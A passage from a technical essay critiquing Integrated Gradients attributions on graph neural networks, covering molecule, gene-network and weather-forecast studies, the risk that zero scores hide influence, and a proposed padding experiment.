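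The plain gradient does highlight the oxygen, because the slots for other elements have nonzero slopes. IG multiplies those slopes by zero because the slots contain 0. Matuszek and colleagues consider the gradient's success accidental, since it doesn't highlight another essential atom, the neighbour of the fluorine. IG misses that atom too, and didn't produce a perfect ranking for any of the 9,999 molecules tested with this network.

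### Gene networks

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation methods on artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, with one feature per node. Most nodes had random values near zero. The values of a few signal nodes, which determined the answer, were shifted up for one class and down for the other. In four kinds of pattern, IG gave the signal nodes 65% to 93% of the total absolute score, compared with 27% to 77% for the plain gradient.

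The paper doesn't state the baseline. If it was zero, the test favoured IG, because the signal nodes were usually furthest from the baseline. The test wouldn't show how IG treats a node that matters while its value is zero.

Higgins and colleagues then trained a network to tell breast cancer from normal tissue, using 1,222 samples. The nodes were genes, and the edges were known interactions between their proteins. The average absolute IG score was 0 for four well-known cancer genes (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC), while their direct neighbours scored highly. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern and use it to look for other genes that may be important in disease.

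A simpler explanation may be that the four genes' input values always equalled the baseline. Each gene would then score zero in every sample, as an average absolute score of exactly zero requires. The plain gradient was not zero for TP53 and ESR1, so the network did respond to their values. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also multiplies by the input value, gave BRCA1 a score of 0 as well. The paper doesn't report the four genes' input values, so the cause is still unknown, but it would be easy to check whether they equal the baseline.

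### Deletion tests on weather forecasts

*GNN-VIEW*, a tool for inspecting graph networks that model the weather and oceans, uses IG with the long-term average of each input as its baseline. To check the scores, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) replaced a trained weather network's inputs with their averages from the training data, starting with the highest-scoring ones. This changed the forecast more than replacing inputs at random or starting with the largest values. The result held for forecasts of Hurricane Laura, 50 forecasts chosen at random, and 50 with especially large errors.

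That is good evidence that IG's high scores identify inputs that matter, but the test can't check IG's zero scores. If the two sets of averages are the same, an input at its average value gets a score of zero, and replacing it with the average changes nothing. Suppose the air pressure somewhere is average, but low pressure there would have changed the forecast to a storm. Both IG and the deletion test would give the pressure a zero. The test also replaces values without removing any points from the graph, so it doesn't measure presence influence.

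### The missing experiment

The experiments above use real nodes, other kinds of padding or other explanation methods. No one seems to have run IG on padded graphs and then tested the padding nodes that score zero.

Researchers could test directly whether zero-scored padding nodes matter by training an unmasked network on padded graphs, computing the IG scores, and then running each test graph with several amounts of padding, including none. They would record how much the output moves and how often the decision changes. A second network with complete masks would serve as a control, since padding should have no effect on it. Running the same test on a hand-built network where the correct effect is known, like the four-node example, would show whether the test can detect an influence.

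The researchers could vary the amount of padding at random during training so that no amount is unfamiliar. For image networks in critical uses, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues similarly recommend inserting random rows and columns of zeros into the training pictures, so that a stray line of zeros is less likely to cause unpredictable behaviour later.
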